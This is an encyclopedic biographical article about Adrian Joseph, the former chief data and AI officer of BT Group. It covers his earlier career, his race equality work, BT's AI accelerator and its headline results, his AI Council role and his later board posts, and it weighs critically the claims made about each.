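# Adrian Joseph: his career in data and AI, his work at BT Group and his advice on UK AI policy

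## Who Adrian Joseph is and his career before BT

Adrian Joseph is a British technology executive who ran data and artificial intelligence (AI) at the telecommunications company BT Group from 2020 until August 2023. Over the same years he sat on the AI Council, the independent expert committee that advised the UK government on AI, and in February 2023 he gave evidence to Parliament about AI. His views carried weight because he was advising the government while applying AI in a company of more than 100,000 people.

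Joseph's last title at BT was chief data and AI officer, the executive responsible for how a company manages its data and builds and uses AI. This officer decides which records the company keeps, who may use them, and which tasks to give to software that learns from those records. A chief technology officer usually has a wider remit, which at a phone company includes the networks and the computer systems behind them. An AI researcher invents and tests methods, mostly for other researchers to judge. Companies divide these roles differently, but Joseph came to his from the commercial side. He studied economics and business, his early jobs were in marketing, consultancy and sales, and his published biographies list no research or engineering post.

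### Education and first jobs

Most of those biographies come from speaker agencies, which take bookings for him and so have a reason to flatter him. One agency, Champions Speakers, lists a BA in economics from the University of Manchester and an MBA from what is now Alliance Manchester Business School. In 2019 he completed a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in what the agency calls "Artificial Strategy", presumably a slip for AI and strategy. By the agency's dates, he had then been head of AI at the consulting firm EY for about a year.

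The agency also publishes the fullest dated list of his jobs, with a starting year for each:

| From | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Ford Motor Company | Brand manager |
| 1998 | A.T. Kearney | Principal consultant |
| 2003 | Trafficmaster | Group sales and marketing director |
| 2006 | Google | Director of automotive |
| 2009 | Google | Managing director, Google Enterprise |
| 2011 | Google | Head of search advertising; director of customer solutions and relations |
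| 2014 | Google | Director of enterprise analytics services |
| 2017 | EY | Partner, head of data and analytics |
| 2018 | EY | Partner, head of AI |
| 2020 | BT Group | Managing director, group AI and data solutions |

Little is public about the first three jobs beyond their titles. A brand manager at a car maker manages marketing for a model or group of models, and A.T. Kearney is a management consultancy. Trafficmaster seems to be the company listed as Teletrac Navman (UK) in Zonebourse's investor database entry, *Adrian Joseph*. Teletrac Navman supplies route finding, live traffic information and tracking for company vehicle fleets. This is a kind of data business, but Joseph worked in sales and marketing there.

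Sources differ on how long Joseph worked before joining Google. Direct Line Group's *Board changes* (2020), the insurer's announcement to the London Stock Exchange of his appointment to its board, says he spent ten years at Google and, before that, "some 15 years" in the car industry and management consultancy. Counting back from his arrival at EY in 2017 puts the start of his career at about 1992. Champions Speakers has him starting at Ford in 1996 and at Google by 2006, which leaves only ten years for everything before Google. The difference over his time at Google, ten years against eleven, is probably rounding, but the gap of about five years before Google is harder to explain that way.

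One possibility is that Joseph became a brand manager in 1996 but had joined Ford, or another car company, some time earlier. Another is that he worked before one or both of his degrees. Chapman (2018), in *Just 13 per cent of UK technology firm board members are women*, quoted him in The Independent as saying it was "only through life changing events that I returned to education", and that he moved into technology later. The Motivational Speakers Agency places both degrees before Ford. If that order is right, any earlier job is missing from the agencies' accounts. Direct Line's figure deserves more trust than an agency's, because a listed company answers to its shareholders for what it announces. But "some 15 years" is a round number, and both versions could be true if the agency's list is incomplete.

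### Google, 2006 to 2017

Joseph joined Google as director of automotive, which presumably meant selling advertising to the car trade, an industry he already knew. In 2009 he took over Google Enterprise in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This division sold Google's products to other businesses. An interview he gave to CXO (2010), a magazine for senior managers, while at Google is the best evidence of his work there.

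He described four groups of products that Google sold to businesses. The first was its search technology, which companies could use on their own websites and internal files. The second was Google Maps and Google Earth, to which they could add their own information. The third was Postini, which screened and archived email. The fourth, which he talked about most, was Google Apps, a package that included Gmail and let several people work on one document or spreadsheet at the same time. He said Google released new or improved features every week or two, after testing them on its own employees and then on some of its consumer users.

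All of this depended on persuading companies to keep their data on another company's computers, and Joseph spent much of the interview making a sales case for cloud computing. He defined the cloud by three features: an outside company runs it, many customers share the same machines, and people reach it through a web browser. To explain its security, he compared a customer's data to a letter that Google scrambled, shredded and scattered across several data centres, though he granted that "encrypt" was "not quite the right word". He also pointed to yearly external audits and to tools that let customers take their data out if they wanted to leave.

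Joseph was more convincing on how organisations adopt new tools. He argued that the way managers thought about technology was holding companies back, and that the technology itself had stopped being the obstacle some time ago. He expected firms to learn to trust outside suppliers for computing, as they had for electricity after once generating their own. When the airline KLM adopted Google Apps, it found that more than half of its cabin crew already used Gmail privately. Joseph concluded that staff would not tolerate worse tools at work than at home for long, and he told IT directors not to underestimate the cultural side of the change.

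Joseph was selling collaboration software, and some of his evidence was weaker than he made it sound. He cited research by Google and The Future Foundation that had found a correlation of 0.81 between collaboration and innovation, and later in the interview he called this an "almost perfect line". A correlation of 0.81 is strong, but on the usual reading it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained (0.81 squared is roughly 0.66). It also can't show whether collaboration leads to innovation or innovative companies collaborate more.

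In 2010 his subject was cloud software, and AI does not come up in the interview. A year later he returned to advertising, as head of the business that sold advertisements alongside search results.

Joseph turned to data in 2014, when he moved to an analytics post while still at Google. Champions Speakers calls the post director of enterprise analytics services, while Direct Line Group gave his last Google role as "Director, Analytics and Measurement Services, EMEA". These may be two names for one job, or the title may have changed before he left. Direct Line's version is more informative because it includes measurement, which in advertising means working out whether people who saw an advertisement went on to visit a website or buy something. If that was his job, Joseph came to data through advertising, helping Google's customers see what their spending had brought in.

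### EY, 2017 to 2020

Joseph first had AI in his job title at EY (formerly Ernst & Young), one of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, but it is unclear exactly when. According to Champions Speakers, he joined in 2017 as head of data and analytics and became head of AI in 2018. EY's press release on Finextra, *EY welcomes five new innovation-focused banking partners*, describes him as having "joined EY last year from Google as Head of AI", which could mean that he held the title from the start or only by the time of the release. He held an AI role by November 2018, when Chapman called him EY's artificial intelligence partner.

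Joseph's work at EY was consultancy for banks, insurers and similar firms. Direct Line Group described him as a senior partner who headed EY's UK data and analytics practice for financial services and sat on its European Innovation Board. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Adrian Joseph OBE appointed as new Non-Executive Director* (2024) gives nearly the same description but calls it the "Data and AI practice". Champions Speakers also mentions robotic process automation, which is software that does repetitive clerical tasks such as copying figures between systems. None of these sources names a client or a project, so it is hard to say what Joseph's teams built or how much of it was AI in a strict sense. Consulting firms at the time often sold data analysis, automation and machine learning as one package.

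Later biographies overstate how long Joseph has worked in data and AI. The London Speaker Bureau credits him with over 20 years' experience in "AI, big data, analytics, and digital strategy", and Great British Speakers makes much the same claim. Both were writing after he left BT in 2023, and twenty years before that he was running sales and marketing at Trafficmaster. The figure is accurate only if "digital strategy" is defined very loosely. Gaming Intelligence, a trade publication, wrote that before BT he had spent over a decade in "senior data, analytics and AI roles" at Google and EY. Going by the dated list, he held such roles from 2014 to 2020, about six years. He spent the rest of his time at Google working on advertising and office software.

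### Business in the Community, the OBE and the 2018 ranking

Alongside these jobs, Joseph worked extensively on race equality in business, and the public honours he received before BT were for this work at least as much as for his work in technology. From 2011 to 2016 he chaired the race equality campaign of Business in the Community, a charity through which British companies work on social problems. The campaign began in 1995 as Race for Opportunity, and its earlier chairs included senior figures from British Airways, Royal Mail and Lloyds Banking Group.

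The best-documented work from his time as chair was on youth unemployment. By 2011 the job market was recovering from the financial crisis for many young people, but much less so for young Black men. According to Business in the Community's *Then Now Next* (2025), the campaign recruited a panel of sixteen young people from ethnic minority and disadvantaged backgrounds to work with its leaders, and in 2013 Joseph led a visit with the panel to look into the disparity. In a 2014 pilot, ten employers, including Google, ran mentoring groups for unemployed young people together with the Brixton Jobcentre and the Department for Work and Pensions. Of the 90 who took part, 70 were in full-time work within six months. The charity ran further pilots in 20 places in 2018, and in 2019 the department adopted the groups as a recognised approach for all young jobseekers.

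On the web page for Business in the Community's *Then, Now, Next*, Joseph says the campaign's initiatives "reshaped government approaches to youth employment". The department's decision gives this claim some support, although the decision came three years after he had stepped down. The figure of 70 out of 90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the charity was reporting on its own scheme and gives no comparison group. Youth unemployment was also falling across the country in 2014, so some of the 70 would have found work anyway.

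While he was chair, the campaign also produced its largest piece of research, a 2015 survey of race at work conducted with the polling company YouGov. The survey received 24,457 responses from employees, and BT was among the companies that supported it. Business in the Community credits the survey with prompting the government to commission an independent review the following year from Baroness McGregor-Smith, who had chaired the campaign before Joseph.

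Joseph received an OBE (Officer of the Order of the British Empire) in the 2019 New Year Honours "For services to Equality and to Diversity in Business." The London Gazette published the entry in its *New Year Honours List* (2018) on 29 December 2018, under his full name, Adrian Christopher Joseph. The entry doesn't mention technology or an employer, so the honour isn't evidence of his standing in AI.

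The other distinction that his biographers repeat is a ranking from November 2018. Champions Speakers and the Motivational Speakers Agency both say that the Financial Times named him one of the ten most influential black, Asian and minority ethnic technology leaders in the UK. Gaming Intelligence wrote that the newspaper had "voted" him the most influential of all. Both claims can be true, and evidence from the time favours first place. Chapman reported on the day of the launch that Joseph "came out on top" of the list. The list did have numbered places, as AbilityNet's *Kush Kanodia announced as one of the top 10 most influential Black* reports that one of the charity's trustees came tenth.

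The credit to the Financial Times needs more correction than the placing does. The Voice reported that the newspaper launched the list but that a board recruitment firm, Inclusive Boards, produced it. The firm's *Inclusive Tech Alliance Report* (2018) describes a partnership with the newspaper and thanks the list's nominees for their time. The word "voted" is also doubtful. Diversity in Tech gives the criteria as a senior role, influence within an organisation and across a community, and work to advance the technology sector outside the day job. A partner at a large firm who had chaired a national race equality campaign for five years would do well on all of these without any technical achievement.

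The list came out alongside a study of 500 large technology firms in which Inclusive Boards found that almost three quarters of boards had no ethnic minority members. Joseph told Chapman that he wanted more people from diverse communities to know about the "enormous opportunities in tech". In June 2019 he also came 13th in the EMpower list of 100 ethnic minority executives, as reported in Accountancy Age's *Big Four scoop diversity honours while “alarming pay gaps” remain* (2019).

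He stayed involved with Business in the Community after he left EY. In 2020, his first year at BT, he conceived and co-hosted a BT-sponsored event with the charity for 300 senior executives. INvolve, the organisation behind the EMpower lists, credits the event with raising the number of employers signed up to the charity's Race at Work Charter by 35 per cent, to more than 500.

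## His work at BT, 2020 to 2023

Joseph joined BT in 2020 as managing director of Group AI and Data Solutions, and Champions Speakers lists him as chief data and AI officer from 2021. His job may have changed less than his title. He introduced himself as chief data and AI officer in a Google Cloud (2022) video in March, but a BT press release in October quoted him as "Managing Director, Data & AI". His successor also appears under both titles. Joseph left BT in August 2023, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital, whose board he joined a year later. For much of his time at BT, he was also a director of the insurer Direct Line.

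### The Digital unit

BT reorganised its technology staff about a year after Joseph arrived. BT (2021) announced a new unit called Digital on 11 January, to start work on 1 April, and hired Harmeen Mehta from the telecoms company Bharti Airtel to run it. Mehta reported to the chief executive, Philip Jansen, and sat on BT's Executive Committee. Digital took over data and AI from the Strategy and Transformation department, whose head was leaving, along with IT and product strategy. Joseph therefore ran one part of Mehta's unit. The networks stayed with the chief technology officer, Howard Watson.

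Champions Speakers puts his team at about 1,600 people in the UK, India and Hungary. BT's announcements confirm where the team was based but not its size. In October 2022 the company mentioned only its "growing data & AI teams". The figure of 1,600 is plausible for a company of BT's size, though it may include contractors. BT (2022) told investors in March that subcontractors made up 80 per cent of Digital's people, a share it wanted to cut to below half by 2027.

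At the same briefing, BT set the team a goal of making data and AI worth more than £500 million to the company over five years, through lower costs and better service. Joseph liked to express this as "pound per petabyte". A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and BT held about 29 of them, so the goal was roughly £17 million per petabyte. BT gave a value for three uses: planning fibre routes, predicting what its corporate customers would buy, and identifying 98,000 premises to which Openreach, its network subsidiary, might sell full-fibre connections. Together they come to £159 million, less than a third of the goal, and even that total is generous because it adds possible sales to savings and profit.

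The team also tried to earn money directly from the data. *All Adrian Joseph articles*, a page of summaries from the telecoms trade publication TelcoTitans, covers the launch of Active Intelligence, a BT unit that sells information about people's movements based on mobile phone data. BT later reported that the unit's sales grew by 53 per cent in the year to March 2023, but did not give the amount.

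Most of this depended on moving BT's data out of its old systems and onto Google's computers. BT (2022) announced a five-year partnership with Google Cloud on 10 March. Joseph had spent 2010 urging companies to make the same move, and now he was a customer himself. He gave much the same explanation as before, saying that BT wanted a partner that could help with its culture as well as its technology.

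### The AI accelerator

The best-documented product of his time at BT is the AI Accelerator, which BT Group (2022) announced on 3 October. His team built it with Datatonic, a data and AI consultancy. The platform is for turning a working prototype into a system that staff or customers use every day. This involves connecting the model to live data, getting approval from the privacy and security teams, and arranging updates and monitoring. If each team invents its own way of doing this, the work can take longer than building the model.

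The accelerator gives every team the same tools and templates. As a model moves towards deployment, built-in triggers make sure its developers put it through BT's privacy, security and ethics assessments. Once the model is running, the platform compares its behaviour with a baseline and alerts a data scientist if the two diverge.

Joseph said the platform had checks for explainability, biased data and model drift. A model is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular result, such as which facts about a customer led it to predict that they would leave. Data is biased when it misrepresents the people or things the model will be used on. For example, a model trained mainly on customers who use BT's app may do badly with those who phone. Model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions become different from those in the training data, for example when a price rise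 changes which customers leave and why.

BT set itself a target of cutting the core of the process from six months in April 2022 to six days by March 2023. In February 2023, Joseph told MPs at a hearing on AI governance that the time to put AI into use had fallen from about 180 days at the start of 2022 to about 20 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). That 89 per cent cut is impressive if the two figures measure the same thing, but with a month to go, the time was still more than three times the target. BT Group's *Harnessing the power of tech to connect for good*, a web page that seems to date from later in 2023, gives the cut as "over 90%". This would mean fewer than 18 days, so either the process had sped up slightly or the figure was rounded up.

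These figures measure how quickly BT could release a model, not how many it released or whether they were any good. BT also seems to have added the monitoring after the templates. In October 2022 it wrote that the accelerator would monitor models "over time", and Zoe Webster, the AI director on Joseph's team, described tracking their performance as a future step. Four months later Joseph described the drift and bias checks as built in, but he didn't say how many of BT's models they covered.

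### Field engineers and the other results

Joseph told MPs that using AI techniques to organise the work of engineers who install and repair lines had produced 400,000 more visits, cut travel time by 17 per cent and taken 39,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide "out of the system". He gave no starting year, period or total number of visits, so it is hard to know what the gains are relative to. The figure for visits at least looks believable. BT wrote in its annual report that over 29,000 of its engineers could use its skills training scheme. For that many engineers, the gain would be about 14 visits each, or a little more than one a month if it came over one year.

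The carbon figure is harder to accept. In the same annual report, BT Group (2023) credited Openreach's "intelligent scheduling system" with saving £39 million and just 22 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. BT doesn't make clear whether Joseph meant this system, but if he did, the two carbon figures for it differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

Both carbon figures, 22 tonnes and 39,000 tonnes, may be misleading. BT also reported that adding just over 1,000 electric vehicles had saved more than 2,200 tonnes, or about two tonnes per vehicle. At that rate, about ten electric vehicles would save 22 tonnes. A system that saves £39 million a year presumably saves more carbon than that, so "22 tonnes" may be a misprint, perhaps for 22,000. But 39,000 tonnes looks too high for a single year. Tabahriti reported for Reuters in 2026 that Openreach has 24,000 vans. If each emits two to four tonnes a year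 (the new electric vehicles had probably been on the road for only part of the year), then 17 per cent less travel would save roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes. This rough estimate suggests that Joseph was quoting a total for several years.

If so, part of the saving may date from before he arrived. BT had long used AI to organise field work. Wang, Skeete and Owusu studied four such projects there over 20 years; Owusu led research on service operations at BT. The University of Essex's *Many Objective Optimised Type-2 Fuzzy Logic Workforce Allocation System enabled productivity improvements*, a case study for a national assessment of research, describes one system in detail. BT used to draw up its engineers' working areas with spreadsheets and maps, which took months. In 2011 it began paying researchers at Essex to find a better way. Their software tries millions of layouts and keeps improving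 the best ones, looking for areas that need little driving and match the engineers' skills to the jobs. Because estimates of workload and travel are never exact, it uses fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true.

The university reported that this tool raised productivity by 7 per cent, reduced travel by 3 per cent and saved 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2015 and 2020. Joseph's 17 per cent is much larger, so BT may well have made further gains under him. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 17 per cent is due to his team.

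Joseph told the committee that before joining he hadn't known that BT had 25 years of AI research behind it, worked with 20 leading universities, or filed more AI patents than anyone else in the UK. Freshfields' *Patents over AI new research puts UK inventors 6th*, a law firm's summary of a patent study, also lists BT first among the most active UK-based filers, and TelcoTitans' *BT shines light on AI in the East* calls the company the UK's top AI patent filer. Joseph's team mostly added the means of putting such work to use: the data platform, the accelerator and the rules that went with them.

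Joseph gave fewer figures for his other examples. He said BT used AI to detect nuisance calls, cyber-attacks and network faults, and to connect callers to the most suitable agent. It was also looking at whether a home wi-fi hub could sense that an elderly person had fallen. BT's annual report has some figures on the same subjects but doesn't attribute them to AI. BT's mobile network, EE, was blocking over 4 million unwanted calls and spam messages a week. Openreach's fault rate fell by 4.8 per cent in a year, though at least some of that probably came from replacing copper lines with fibre. The clearest support for Joseph's general claim is "AI powered intelligent automation" at Openreach, which BT said was saving over £35 million a year.

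### Responsible AI and the make-up of the team

When an MP asked what BT was doing about the risks of AI, Joseph pointed to its responsible AI framework. BT Group's *Responsible AI* lists the framework's four principles as "for good, accountable, fair, and open". Under these principles, AI should improve people's lives, BT takes responsibility for how it uses AI, staff look for bias and deal with it, and the company is transparent about where it uses AI. Joseph said BT was "keeping scores" against the framework but did not say what the scores were.

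BT's Responsible Tech Steering Group reviewed new AI systems before the company built them into its business. Joseph said it brought together privacy lawyers, other legal staff and technology teams to look at possible risks. Its remit extends beyond AI to issues such as children's rights and sales to high-risk countries. BT also wrote a standard for building, buying and using AI, and a guide for staff who deal with suppliers. The company describes these procedures but gives no case in which the group stopped or changed a system, which would be the best evidence that it had real power.

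Joseph helped to apply this framework, but he wasn't its only author. Kahn (2021), BT's director of responsible tech and human rights, wrote in *Accelerating Growth Through Responsible Tech* that the company had reset its approach after launching a new strategy in 2020. The steering group was still meeting in 2024, after Joseph had left, with AI among its topics (BT Group, 2024). BT Group later announced in its *Modern Slavery Statement* (2026) that its full board would take over the oversight of responsible technology from a board committee.

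Joseph saw recruitment as part of the same effort, because he believed that more diverse teams would build less biased systems. He told MPs that 30 per cent of the data scientists on BT's AI teams were women, compared with one in ten across the UK, and that over 25 per cent came from black, Asian or other ethnic minority groups. One of his first steps was to hire a woman as head of AI, presumably Webster. The percentages cover only the data scientists, who may have been a small part of the 1,600. He gave no earlier figures to show how much the teams had changed under him.

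### The 2025 target

BT had promised investors "AI led Operations by 2025". The slide from March 2022 covers only service operations, the work of dealing with faults and requests that staff log as "tickets". BT wanted to cut both the number of tickets and the average time to resolve one by 30 to 40 per cent, and to gain £100 million from doing so.

When the MP Graham Stringer asked Joseph why BT had chosen 2025 and what such operations would look like, he talked about the accelerator and the responsible AI framework but didn't mention tickets. Joseph, who left BT before 2025, said he hoped the company would get there sooner but was "happy enough to put 2025 in the public domain".

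It is unclear whether BT met the target. Its announcements since then have mostly been about newer work. In September 2024 Digital launched GenAI Gateway, which gives BT's systems access to large language models (AI systems that produce and process language) from companies such as Anthropic and Meta. Amazon announced the launch in *BT Group's Digital unit launches GenAI Gateway platform powered by AWS*. By 2026 Openreach was using Google's tools to analyse its vans' routes and fault patterns. Projects like these show that AI has spread through BT's operations, but they don't replace the ticket and repair figures that BT gave investors as its measure.

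### His departure and his successors

On 17 May, three months before Joseph left, BT Group (2023) published a statement by Jansen that the company would rely on "a much smaller total workforce" towards the end of the decade. BT planned to cut 55,000 jobs by 2030, according to ITPro's *Philip Jansen to leave BT within year, firm staying the course*, and expected about 10,000 of those cuts to come from automation and better digital services. In RCR Wireless's report of Jansen's forecast, AI was one of the technologies that would replace those 10,000 workers. Joseph's departure isn't evidence of what he thought of the forecast.

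His successor was Deepika Adusumilli, who had led product work at Nokia and Telefónica, according to TelcoTitans' *BT people moves*. Webster left in the spring of 2024, and Purnell (2024), in *BT Peoplewatch*, reported that BT was rearranging its data and AI leadership. Adusumilli was still in charge when Digital launched GenAI Gateway that September, but she has since left. TelcoTitans' *BT Data & AI chief Deepika Adusumilli exits* reported that BT was "working through" what data leadership it needed. It is unclear who does the job now, or whether it is still a single post.

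## His government advisory and board posts

At BT, Joseph was an executive with staff and a budget, and he was responsible for what his teams built. In most of his other posts he has been a non-executive director or an expert adviser, roles that don't involve managing operations.

A non-executive director sits on an organisation's board but is not one of its managers. Non-executives question the plans and results that managers bring to the board, vote on the largest decisions and help to choose the chief executive. In a British company, they share legal responsibility for those decisions with the executives on the board. An expert adviser has no vote, and whoever asked for the advice is free to ignore it.

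Boards decide together, and companies rarely publish who argued for what, which limits how much credit Joseph can take for what these organisations did. Appointment announcements are good evidence of what an organisation wanted from him, but not of what he did there. More is public about his work at Great Ormond Street Hospital, because the hospital publishes its board minutes.

### The Home Office and the civil service

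Joseph's earliest known government post was on the board of the Home Office, the department in charge of immigration and policing. GOV.UK lists him as a non-executive director there until January 2020 but gives no starting date. The agency Speakers Associates says he started in 2015. If that is right, he joined while he was at Google and stayed for most of his time at EY.

Government departments use non-executives much as companies do. The Ministry of Justice's *Appointment and reappointment of Non-Executive Directors to the Departmental Board* describes the ministry's own as "senior figures from outside the department". But a department's board has less power than a company's, because ministers decide policy. The board mostly advises on whether the department can carry out that policy, based on its budget, staff, projects and risks.

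According to the London Speaker Bureau, Joseph helped the Home Office "develop its data, AI, digital and diversity strategies". The subjects match his experience, but "develop" probably overstates his role. Officials normally write such strategies, and a non-executive is more likely to comment on the drafts. His experience in diversity may have been as good a reason to appoint him as his experience in technology. In 2015 he had been in his first data job for only about a year, but he had chaired Business in the Community's race equality campaign for four years.

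He also joined the Civil Service People Board in 2018, according to Champions Speakers. Great Ormond Street Hospital names the Cabinet Office People Board instead, which is probably the same body, since the Cabinet Office oversees the civil service. The name suggests that the board dealt with the government's own workforce, but neither source describes his work there.

### The AI Council

The government created the AI Council under the AI Sector Deal, an industry support package that it announced in 2018 and valued at about £1 billion. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* describes the Council's purpose as promoting both the adoption and the ethical use of AI. The deal also created the Office for AI, a unit shared by two departments, whose duties included acting on the Council's advice. The Council could therefore recommend policies, but it needed ministers and civil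 servants to adopt them.

In 2019 the government named 22 members, including the chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the AI company CognitionX. Many were academics or ran research bodies. Others, such as the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, came from technology companies or from large organisations that used AI, including Ocado, Mastercard and the BBC. Joseph was not among these first members. Champions Speakers says he joined in 2020, the year he moved to BT, and F4 Group's *Adrian Joseph OBE*, another agency profile, dates his membership from 2020 to 2023.

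Joseph would have been an attractive choice for the Council because none of its first members came from a phone company, and he was putting AI to use in a very large one. The Council also planned to work on skills and diversity, which he had campaigned on for years.

The Council's main publication in his time was its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021. It made 16 recommendations, on research, skills and diversity, data and public trust, and the spread of AI through the economy, and also called for a national AI strategy. The government announced in March that it would write one, and published the ten-year *National AI Strategy* that September. The strategy aimed to invest in the long-term needs of AI development, spread the benefits across industries and regions, and govern the technology well. These aims overlap heavily with the Roadmap's subjects, so the Council as a body can fairly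 claim to have influenced the strategy.

Joseph's own part is much harder to establish, and his agencies describe it differently. Champions Speakers credits him with "a pivotal role in developing the National AI Strategy", while Speakers Associates says he contributed to it and F4 Group says he advised the government on it. The more modest descriptions are more credible, because the Roadmap was the joint work of a council of more than twenty people, which he had joined only the year before, and the government decided what went into the strategy. None of the agencies names a recommendation that came from him or a part of the strategy that he changed. He may have been more influential than this suggests, but they give no evidence that his role was "pivotal".

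By early 2023 the Council was calling for investment in large language models, and Joseph made the same case to MPs. The Council ended later that year. By then the government, which still wanted businesses to adopt AI, had set up a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was set up to study the dangers of AI.

### Direct Line and NatWest

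Joseph joined the board of the insurer Direct Line on 1 January 2021, while he was running data and AI at BT. Direct Line's chair, Danuta Gray, said in the company's announcement that a central part of its strategy was to improve its service through "the effective management of data, digital interfaces and automation". She expected Joseph's experience to help the board support the executives in doing this.

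Data matters more to an insurer than to most companies, because an insurer sets prices by estimating how likely a customer is to claim and how much the claim would cost. If its estimates are better than a rival's, it can offer careful drivers a lower price and still make money. But a model that predicts claims accurately can also charge some groups more, for example because of where they live, even if nobody intended it. A director who understood both data and discrimination would have been useful in dealing with this problem. Joseph also joined the board's Corporate Responsibility Committee, though the company did not say whether pricing was part of the committee's work.

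Joseph joined the Technology Advisory Board of NatWest, the banking group, in 2024, according to Champions Speakers. He is not a member of the Group Technology, Innovation and Simplification Committee, a separate body through which NatWest Group's directors oversee the bank's use of technology and data.

The committee's remit includes simplifying the group's technology, which suggests the bank wanted help with a problem familiar to companies that, like BT, have built new systems on top of old ones. AI has since become a bigger part of the agenda. In NatWest Group's *Directorate Changes* (2026), the chair, Rick Haythornthwaite, called technology, cyber and AI "key areas of focus for the Board" when explaining why the bank had appointed Albert Hitchcock, a technology specialist, as a full director.

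### Allwyn and the National Lottery

Joseph became an independent non-executive director of Allwyn UK, which runs the National Lottery, on 1 June 2024. In SBC News' *Adrian Joseph OBE named Non-Exec Director at Allwyn*, the chair, Justin King, said Joseph was chosen for his record in digital technology, data and AI, and for his work on diversity and inclusion. King wanted games "fit for the digital era" and a lottery that was accessible to everyone.

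After Allwyn took over from Camelot, its most urgent technology problem was replacing the systems behind the lottery, both online and in shops, without interrupting the game. By August 2026, Asian Trader reported, the company had invested £450 million in this work. It had updated the technology used by 43,500 retailers, overhauled its website and app, and gained a million active digital users.

That month the chief executive, Andria Vidler, stepped down, and King said that Allwyn had delivered the "major transition milestones" (SBC News, 2026). Joseph was on the board for at least part of this work and would have been well placed to ask whether the new systems were ready, but King credited Vidler with leading the change.

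More digital players also mean more data about each one. A lottery operator can use this data to sell more tickets or to spot people who are spending too much, and its board has to decide how to balance the two. King did not mention this question when commenting on the appointment, but it is probably where a director with Joseph's background could help most.

### Great Ormond Street Hospital

Joseph joined the board of Great Ormond Street, an NHS children's hospital in London, on 1 August 2024. He said he looked forward to working with staff and young patients to use "digital innovation and AI to transform healthcare". The hospital expects its non-executives to help develop its strategy, monitor its performance and represent it externally. He sat on two board committees, one for finance and performance and one for staff and education.

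Joseph spoke three times as a non-executive at the board meeting on 24 September 2025, according to the draft minutes in Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Meeting of the Trust Board* (2025).

In his first question, Joseph asked Rawdy, a former patient who had come to tell the board about his care, what he thought of digital communities. Rawdy said many young people benefited from them, especially as a step towards meeting in person, which could be daunting after a long time in hospital. The director of strategy added that the hospital's forum for young people did not want digital platforms to replace meeting face to face.

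Joseph later suggested using AI in the hospital's new two-year programme to rewrite its values and build them into how it recruits and manages staff. He proposed using tools such as Tortus to summarise group discussions and help rewrite job descriptions. Tortus listens to a consultation and drafts the notes for a clinician to check. The minutes include no reply to his suggestion, and it is not on the list of actions from the meeting.

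His last question was how the hospital tracked health inequalities, meaning differences in care or outcomes between groups of patients, and whether it had set targets. The head of patient experience said that it had a steering group, three areas of focus and a dashboard. She mentioned no targets, and said the hospital was still trying to understand the data before deciding what to change.

The managers raised the larger uses of AI themselves. The chief executive, Matthew Shaw, said a trial of AI that writes up consultations had shown promise in reducing clinicians' workload. He also saw an opportunity to automate discharge summaries, the documents that tell a family and their GP what happened in hospital. The average time to produce one had fallen to a day, but some took much longer.

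The hospital was £2.5 million behind its financial plan after five months, and its finance chief projected that it would miss its year-end target by about £10 million. AI that saves staff time is attractive in that position, but it only saves money if the hospital can then spend less on staff or treat more patients with the same staff. The minutes include no estimate of what the AI tools might save.

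A single meeting is not enough to judge Joseph's contribution, and he may have said more about discharge summaries in the finance and performance committee, which had already discussed them. Still, his suggestion about job descriptions was far from transforming healthcare. The hospital has also begun a more ambitious project with Amazon Web Services and the software company Hyland to explore how it could safely use agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The hospital does not say whether Joseph was involved.

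### Which posts he held in late 2026

It is unclear which of these four posts Joseph still held in late 2026. Speakers Associates lists all four as current and is taking bookings for 2027, but at least one of its entries is probably out of date.

That entry is Direct Line, which the larger insurer Aviva took over in 2025. Direct Line's *Directorate Changes*, published on 27 June 2025, named three directors who would join when the takeover took effect. One was Aviva's chief financial officer and another was already on Aviva's board. The notice covers only the new directors, so it does not show whether Joseph left. But independent directors usually leave in a takeover, because the shareholders they represented are selling their shares.

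The best recent evidence that he still holds a post is for Great Ormond Street Hospital. A version of its *Trust Board* page from December 2025 or later listed him as one of six non-executives, though he may have left since. The page also listed Direct Line as a current post, but the hospital had copied that part of his biography from its 2024 announcement. The claim that he is still at Allwyn and NatWest relies on the agencies, which have been slow to update their profiles.

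### Talks, articles and private advice since BT

Since leaving BT, Joseph has also worked as a speaker and a private adviser. The London Speaker Bureau describes him as an AI adviser to the private equity sector. Champions Speakers says that at least ten founders of AI businesses in health, farming and climate trust his expertise, though neither agency names any clients.

In 2023 he spoke at the opening of the AI Summit Fringe, a series of events in London around the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In 2024 he wrote an article for the AI Journal about AI adoption and the UK economy. The Champions Speakers agency lists both but does not summarise what he argued.

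Speakers Associates describes his current talks in more detail. One is about how large companies can make money from AI, another is about which jobs it will replace or change, and a third is about using it to reduce inequality. These descriptions are advertisements, so they show what he talks about more reliably than what he concludes.

The agency attributes one clear argument to Joseph, that the technology is seldom the reason companies fail to profit from AI. In its account, success depends on how a company organises the work, whether it has the right people, and whether its leaders are willing to wait for results. Joseph had said much the same about cloud computing in 2010.

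His work at BT gives the argument some support, because the AI accelerator got models into use faster without needing better ones. The advice to be patient is harder to test, because a leader whose AI project has not paid off can always ask for more time. A board needs a way to tell a slow success from a failure, and BT's investors had the same problem with its 2025 target.

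## What he told MPs about AI in February 2023

On 22 February 2023 Joseph gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee for its inquiry into how the UK should govern AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months earlier, and the MPs asked about it repeatedly. Joseph appeared alongside Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, and Hugh Milward, who ran corporate and legal affairs for Microsoft in the UK. Google and Microsoft were building language models and putting them into search engines and office software, while BT was more of a customer.

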